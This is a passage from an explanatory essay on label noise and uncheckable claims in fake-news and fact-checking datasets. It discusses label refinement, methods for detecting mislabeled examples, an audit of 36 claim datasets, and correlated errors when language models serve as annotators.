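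Deleting such items can make a detector rely more on shortcuts. In the TruthSeeker counts, only 44 of 10,664 tweets that mention Biden were labelled true. A detector that relied on the name would give those 44 labels a probability of 0.4% and a loss of about 5.5, so low-loss selection would probably remove them. The remaining tweets that mention Biden would all be labelled false. A developer who tested the new detector on data cleaned in the same way would even see its score improve.

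One safeguard is to have a person check the doubtful labels. Sharma, Ferrara and Liu (2022) call their approach label refinement in *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse*. They started with about 14,600 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, each labelled by the reputation of the news site it linked to. They trained a detector on these labels and grouped users who retweeted one another into communities. Some communities mostly shared unreliable sites, and others mostly shared reliable ones.

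The method keeps a label if a confident detector and the user's community both support it, and flips the label if both contradict it. If the two signals conflict or the detector is unsure, a person checks the label. If nobody is available, the method removes the tweet. When the community gives no clear signal, the method relies on the detector alone, provided the detector is confident.

Sharma and colleagues tested this on 256 tweets that they had labelled using fact-checks and news reports. The percentages they report imply these counts:

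| | Original label wrong | Original label correct |
|---|---|---|
| Method doubted the label | 37 | 56 |
| Method kept the label | 7 | 156 |

The method flagged most of the wrong labels, but it flagged more correct labels than wrong ones. Of the 56 correct labels it flagged, it would have sent 51 to a person for review and reversed the other five. Without a reviewer, about a quarter of all the correct labels would have been lost or reversed.

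The flips are particularly risky for unusual true stories. If someone in a community that mostly shares anti-vaccine sites posts an accurate article from a reliable site, the community counts as evidence against the correct label. The detector's data also includes who posted and shared the tweet, so both signals can be wrong for the same reason. Still, training on the refined labels raised macro F1 from 0.812 to 0.845. Having a person also review the proposed flips would take more time but prevent some of the wrong ones.

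### How many errors the methods find

Pickler and colleagues compared many ways of finding wrong labels, using photos and tables of measurements. Each method could flag exactly as many items as there were wrong labels. This table shows the share of the errors that three of the methods missed:

| Photos | Labels wrong | Loss at end of training | Averaged predictions | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
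| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10N, real errors | 9% | 34% | 23% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10N, more real errors | 40% | 16% | 13% | 17% |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 38% | 32% | 28% | 38% |
| Food-101N, real errors | 19% | 44% | 35% | 45% |

The middle method averages the model's predictions over all of training and compares the recorded label with the most probable alternative. It was the most reliable overall, although other methods did better in some settings. Confident learning usually did worse than simpler scores, and getting predictions on unseen items was generally not worth the extra work of training several models.

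The same percentages also determine how many correct labels the methods would delete, because each method flags as many items as there are errors. For every error it misses, it flags a correctly labelled item instead. On the food photos, even the averaging method would remove 35 correct labels for every 65 wrong ones.

In one clothing category, 1,185 labels were wrong and only 149 were correct. Most methods did no better there than guessing at random. With so many wrong labels, the model had little chance to learn what the category looked like.

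The benchmark contains no text, so its rankings may not carry over to news. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses 19 datasets of text and tables, with errors from automatic labelling rules. It describes these errors as more realistic than random flips. But its experiments use a clean validation set, which a developer with only crowd labels doesn't have.

A 2026 method by Mao and colleagues still requires a small set of items with clean labels. It gives each training item two separate scores, one for trust in the recorded label and one for trust in the model's prediction. Both can be low, so an item with a doubtful label and a doubtful prediction has little influence on training. The method learns the scores by testing whether following the label or the prediction improves results on the clean set. It raised average accuracy on photos. For fake news, the clean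 set would have to include true but unusual stories, because otherwise the model could learn to reject them without doing worse on that set.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) offers a test closer to fact-checking. Its dataset, TRIVIA+, records whether a language model's answer agrees with a given text. It has clean labels and four noisy sets: one from a language model acting as judge, two from annotators who disagreed with the final label, and one with random flips. The judge's labels were right only 74.9% of the time. A researcher can train on each noisy set, apply a correction method and score the result against the clean labels. This would show whether a method that corrects random errors also corrects mistakes made by people or by a language model.

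## An audit of datasets for claims that cannot be checked

These correction methods are all meant to recover an item's correct label, so they can't help with an item that has none. Thibault and colleagues, who used word counts to reveal the shortcuts in TruthSeeker, tried to measure how common such items are. Their audit covers 36 datasets of claims (texts of one or two sentences, including tweets) and nine datasets of longer texts, mostly news articles.

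By the audit's count, experts labelled 21 of the 36 claim datasets and crowds labelled six. The other nine used algorithms, the reputation of the source, a mixture of methods, or people of unstated expertise. The term "expert" fits some datasets only loosely. For example, the Indian dataset IFND is in the expert group, but its claims count as true if they came from newspapers such as *The Statesman*.

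### What the raters had to decide

The raters didn't judge whether a claim was true. They judged whether a language model that received only the claim's text could possibly find out. There were three answers, illustrated here with examples adapted from the instructions:

| Answer | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable as given | Bill Clinton died of poisoning and the authorities ruled it a homicide | The claim names the person and the event |
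| Checkable with a web search | A law lets people go running during Spain's state of alarm | The law has no name here, but the details make it easy to find |
| Not checkable | COVID-19 cases are rising because testing is rising | There is no place or date, and the answer depends on both |

Even an obscure claim can count as checkable in the form given. One example is a comparison of two universities' scores at a 1947 swimming championship, which qualifies because it names the universities, the event and the year.

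Eight experts, three of the audit's authors and five of their colleagues, judged 1,230 claims, about 40 from each dataset. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, judged 300 claims per dataset. Its lenient instructions allowed a claim to count as checkable with search even if the chance of working out its meaning was only about 50%.

At least half of the claims could not be assessed without a search. Even with one, only five of 29 claim datasets reached the audit's threshold of 75% checkable claims. (The team could not retrieve the tweets for the other seven.) Here are the five that passed and some of those that didn't:

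| Dataset | Origin of the claims | Source of the labels | 75% checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Altered sentences from Wikipedia | Crowd | Yes |
| HoVer | Quiz-like questions and answers, rewritten as statements | Crowd | Yes |
| FaVIQ | Questions that people typed into Google | Algorithm, with human checks | Yes |
| FEVEROUS | Wikipedia | Algorithm, according to the audit | Yes |
| Climate-Fever | Claims about the climate found online | Experts | Yes |
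| TruthSeeker | Tweets | Crowd, with PolitiFact's verdicts | No |
| NLP4IF-2021 | Tweets about COVID-19 | Crowd | No |
| LIAR, LIAR-New | Statements checked by PolitiFact | Fact-checkers | No |
| Snopes Fact-news | Claims checked by Snopes | Fact-checkers | No |
| X-Fact | Claims from 85 fact-checking sites | Fact-checkers | No |

Climate-Fever was the only one of about twenty expert-labelled datasets to pass the audit, while two of the few crowd-labelled ones passed. This doesn't mean that crowds label better, because the crowd workers behind FEVER and HoVer wrote self-contained sentences for those datasets, whereas fact-checkers take claims from speeches and posts whose audience already knew the context. The datasets with the most checkable claims are therefore mostly the ones least like real misinformation.

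A pass or fail is also less certain for datasets near the threshold. If exactly 75% of a dataset's claims were checkable, a random sample of 40 could easily give a figure from 62% to 88%. The AI rater's larger sample of 300 claims reduces the margin of error to about five points, but it doesn't remove mistakes the model makes consistently.

Only the AI rater judged the nine datasets of longer texts. It often found these texts more checkable than the claims, as one would expect, since articles usually include names and dates. But most of these datasets take their labels from the publisher, and the audit lists none of the nine as labelled by fact-checkers. Crowds labelled two, BanFakeNews (in Bangla) and FA-KES (about the war in Syria). In BanFakeNews, an article's date alone predicts its label with a macro F1 of 98.3%. So a dataset of checkable articles can still be a poor test of whether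 a detector can check them.

### A senator without a name

Suppose a fact-checker found that Senator A had said at a rally that the earth is flat, and rated the claim "The senator said the earth is flat" true. Another fact-checker investigated the same rumour about Senator B, found nothing, and rated it false. If a dataset builder copies only the claim and the verdict, the dataset will contain the same sentence twice, with opposite labels.

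Both labels are correct, so there is no label noise. But a detector that uses only the text must assign both items the same label, so it will classify exactly one of them correctly.

Thirty raters would do no better. Most would probably answer "false", some because senators rarely say such things and others because the earth is round, which isn't what the claim is about. They would agree strongly and be wrong about Senator A. More skilled raters would have the same problem, since even the fact-checker who investigated Senator A couldn't tell from the sentence alone which of the two cases it came from.

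Statistical correction can make the labels worse. The Dawid-Skene method would rate anyone who answered "true" as less reliable, and low-loss selection would probably discard the correct "true" label, as it did with the emu story.

Restoring the senator's name and the date does work. This is possible for LIAR because PolitiFact publishes the speaker and date of the statements it checks. It is also a fair objection to the audit, because LIAR's failure applies to detectors that see only the statement, and a detector that also receives the speaker's name has an easier task. Many other datasets don't record when someone made the claim or when a fact-checker examined it, so less can be restored.

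*ContextClaim* (2026), a paper on training models to recognise verifiable claims, describes the same problem in a dataset of sentences from political speeches. Without the surrounding speech, it can be hard to tell who a sentence refers to. The tweets in its other dataset were often self-contained, so short social media posts are not always harder to understand out of context than sentences from formal speeches.

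If the context is gone, the claim can only be removed. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a multilingual test of fact-checking by language models, used GPT-3.5 to flag unverifiable claims and GPT-4 to review the flagged ones. This review restores verifiable claims that GPT-3.5 flagged by mistake, but it doesn't catch unverifiable claims that GPT-3.5 missed, because GPT-4 never saw them.

"Checkable" also has more than one meaning. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of misinformation written by language models, scores articles from 1 for pure opinion to 5 for text packed with falsifiable assertions. The claim about the senator is a factual assertion, so it could score high on that scale. A filter that removes only opinions would leave it in the dataset.

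### How far the experts agreed

About a quarter of the claims had one expert reviewer, 60% had two and the rest had three. Pairs of experts agreed 76.9% of the time, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.519. Thibault and colleagues call this agreement substantial, but the kappa is below 0.6, the minimum for that word even on the lenient medical scale. Together, the two figures imply a chance agreement of about 52%, which suggests they measure agreement on the simpler choice between checkable and not checkable. Agreement on all three answers was probably lower.

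Thibault and colleagues argue against settling these disagreements by majority vote. One rater can show that a claim is uncheckable by thinking of two contexts in which it would have different answers, even if everyone else missed the ambiguity. They therefore calculated each dataset's share of checkable claims twice, counting ties first as "not checkable" and then as "checkable", and averaged the two results.

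The rule for counting split ratings can decide whether a dataset passes. Suppose two raters both call 60 of 100 claims checkable, both reject 17 and split on 23. The share of checkable claims is 60% if both raters must agree, 83% if one is enough and 71.5% if each split claim counts as half. Only 83% clears the threshold. Thibault and colleagues report that many datasets had a lot of uncheckable claims even by the most generous count, so their general finding doesn't depend on the rule.

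Their argument for trusting the minority is sound for the senator, but it can't justify accepting every objection, because nearly any sentence has a second reading if a rater is imaginative enough. "Paris is the capital of France" could be about someone called Paris. If each rater has a 10% chance of thinking of some far-fetched alternative, two raters have a 19% chance of raising at least one objection, and thirty have a 96% chance. A rule that accepts every objection would therefore make a dataset look worse the more people examined it. Raters need to judge whether the alternative is plausible, and many of them probably differed on this.

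Checkability was also poor at predicting which individual claims a model would get right. Thibault and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 300 claims per dataset with a search tool, and separately had it rate whether each was checkable. The ratings predicted its successes with an average macro F1 of 51.4% across datasets, hardly better than guessing. The relationship was clearer at the dataset level, with a correlation of 0.563 between the share of checkable claims and the model's score.

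Lucky guesses partly explain the weak result on individual claims. About 73% of the claims in LIAR-New count as false, so a model that defaults to "false" on unclear claims will usually be marked correct, even though it should have declined to answer.

### When a model is right and the label disagrees

A categorical label is chosen from a fixed list, such as "true" and "false". Older detectors produce only this label, so there is little else to compare. A generative model also writes an explanation, and Thibault and colleagues noticed that the explanation was often reasonable even when the model's verdict didn't match the dataset's label.

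FEVER contains the claim that Vietnam is a place, which a model's output disputed on the grounds that Vietnam is not just a place but a country. In other cases, the verdict depends on the date. PolitiFact rated a claim about inflation under President Biden "mostly true" in April 2022, but the model used data up to January 2024 and classified it as false. In LIAR-New, one claim was false only because it came with a fake video, which the text didn't mention.

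To see how common this was, two of the authors read explanations from GPT models with web search and judged whether each was valid:

| Dataset | Verdict differed from the label | Verdict matched the label |
|---|---|---|
| LIAR-New | 55 valid, 30 invalid (of 100) | 76 valid, 1 invalid (of 100) |
| FEVER | 38 valid, 34 invalid (of 100) | Not examined |
| MM-COVID | 39 valid, 3 invalid (of 70) | 89 valid, 0 invalid (of 100) |

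In the remaining cases, the two raters were unsure or disagreed. Thibault and colleagues conclude that accuracy against categorical labels is a reasonable lower bound on a generative model's performance but a terrible upper bound. They argue that this accuracy shouldn't be the only measure for comparing generative models with older detectors, because it understates the generative models' lead.

The lower bound is less firm than it sounds. Suppose a model matches 80% of LIAR-New's labels and the shares in the table apply to it. Counting only the explanations the raters clearly accepted gives 0.80 × 76% + 0.20 × 55%, or about 72%. Counting all but the clearly invalid ones gives about 93%. The measured 80% lies between these two figures.

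The raters also found these judgments hard. On the LIAR-New mismatches they initially agreed 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.36, and both accepted only 38 explanations. The number rose to 55 after they discussed their disagreements. They had read the model's reasoning beforehand, and a fluent argument may have persuaded them. (For MM-COVID the paper reports 44% agreement, but the 42 matching judgments in the table are already 60% of 70.)

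If someone asks whether Vietnam is a place and the model answers "false", that is a bad answer even if the explanation that follows is accurate. I would count it as a model error, and the outdated inflation verdict as a dataset error.

As an alternative, Thibault and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the model's explanation with the fact-checkers' article and score the contradiction between them from 0 to 10. A score of 3 or less counted as valid. Unlike a one-word label, this score allows for differences in date or interpretation. On LIAR-New, the scores matched the human judgments 68% of the time.

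The 68% agreement is a weak result. The raters reached a clear judgment on 85 mismatches and found 55 valid, so calling every explanation valid would have matched their judgments 65% of the time. The researchers also chose the cut-off that worked best on the same examples. They compare the 68% with the raters' own 60%, but the raters could also answer "uncertain", which makes agreement harder. An explanation that avoids definite claims would contradict nothing and score well. The method also needs a fact-checking article, which a new rumour doesn't have. Thibault and colleagues don't recommend it as a main measure.

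Categorical labels are still useful if researchers report them with a baseline. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compares its accuracy results on a sample from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, with the 66% that a system would score by always answering "refuted". Researchers can also remove ambiguous items before testing, as Seo and colleagues did, but the score then applies only to the clearer cases.

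The audit's most practical suggestion is to read 25 random examples that the model got right and 25 that it got wrong. If a quarter of the claims in either group were uncheckable, the chance of seeing none among 25 would be less than one in a thousand. This check matters more as models improve. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, they cause about 31% of the mismatches between predictions and labels for a model that is right 80% of the time, and 84% for one that is right 98% of the time.

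### Language models as raters

Labeling items with a language model is much cheaper than paying thirty people, and it avoids the problem of bored annotators. But the labels depend on the model chosen. In the audit, GPT-4o rated fewer claims as checkable than GPT-4o-mini did. An obvious remedy is to use several models and keep the labels they agree on.

*Beyond Binary Detection* (Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,213 Reddit posts from cancer communities. The model Qwen flagged 1,813 posts as misinformation. When two OpenAI models and one Anthropic model checked those posts, all three labeled only 369 of them (20%) as misinformation.

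A single dissenting model was enough to exclude a post, so Qwen wasn't necessarily wrong about the other 1,444. If each of the three models independently confirmed 59% of the posts, all three would confirm about 20%. Still, a dataset labelled by Qwen alone would have been very different from one that required unanimity.

The models were sometimes wrong even when all four agreed. Cancer specialists examined 200 posts that all four had flagged and 200 that all four had cleared. They found misinformation in 161 of the 400, so at least 39 of the flagged posts contained none. The reported kappa between the models' labels and the specialists' (0.78) implies about 41 false positives and only two or three false negatives.

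Independent errors would almost never produce this many unanimous false alarms. Suppose 1% of posts contain misinformation, and each model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the models erred independently, only about one unanimous flag in a thousand would be wrong, compared with about one in five here.

Two other models showed the same pattern. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 17.1% of the posts that the specialists had not labelled as misinformation, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash wrongly flagged 16.7%. If their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 3% of these posts, but both were wrong on 15.8%. This comparison exaggerates the overlap, since about a sixth of these posts were in the sample because four earlier models had flagged them. Still, it suggests that models from different companies flag the same harmless posts.

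Some of these posts were probably borderline. The specialists sometimes disagreed about whether a person was making a false claim or only asking about it, as when someone asked whether an Epsom salt bath would help an inflamed prostate. If the models treat such questions as claims, adding another model that does the same won't help.

On the full collection, GPT-4o and Gemini agreed about 97.6% of posts, mostly because both left nearly all posts unflagged. Of the posts that at least one model flagged, both flagged only 35%. The researchers kept the 1,730 posts that both flagged as their "high-confidence" set, but they warn that agreement may reproduce the models' shared blind spots.

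Models can also share errors in the opposite direction. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used models to label TikTok videos about breast cancer. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.87, but with human labels at only 0.73 and 0.64, respectively. Of the 19 videos that people had labelled as misinformation, GPT-5.4-mini found 13 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12. These figures are rough because only 50 videos had human labels. The models may have missed some misinformation because they all judged each video from the same single screenshot, so a claim that appeared at another moment was missing from the item, as the senator's name was.

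Studies outside misinformation have found similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote cannot identify which model is correct.

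*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If errors are equally large and correlate at 0.77, averaging forecasts from any number of models reduces error no more than averaging 1.3 independent forecasts would. Averaging forecasts from thirty people whose errors correlate at 0.2 reduces error as much as averaging about 4.4 independent forecasts. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because forecasters who all make the same sensible prediction will all be wrong together when something unlikely happens.

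Some of the errors that models seem to share may be mistakes in the answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. They may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training text. But accurate models would also agree on items with a wrong label, and the test would count their correct answer as a shared mistake. Agreement between models can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher who uses models as raters needs people to check a random sample of the unanimous labels as well as the disputed ones.
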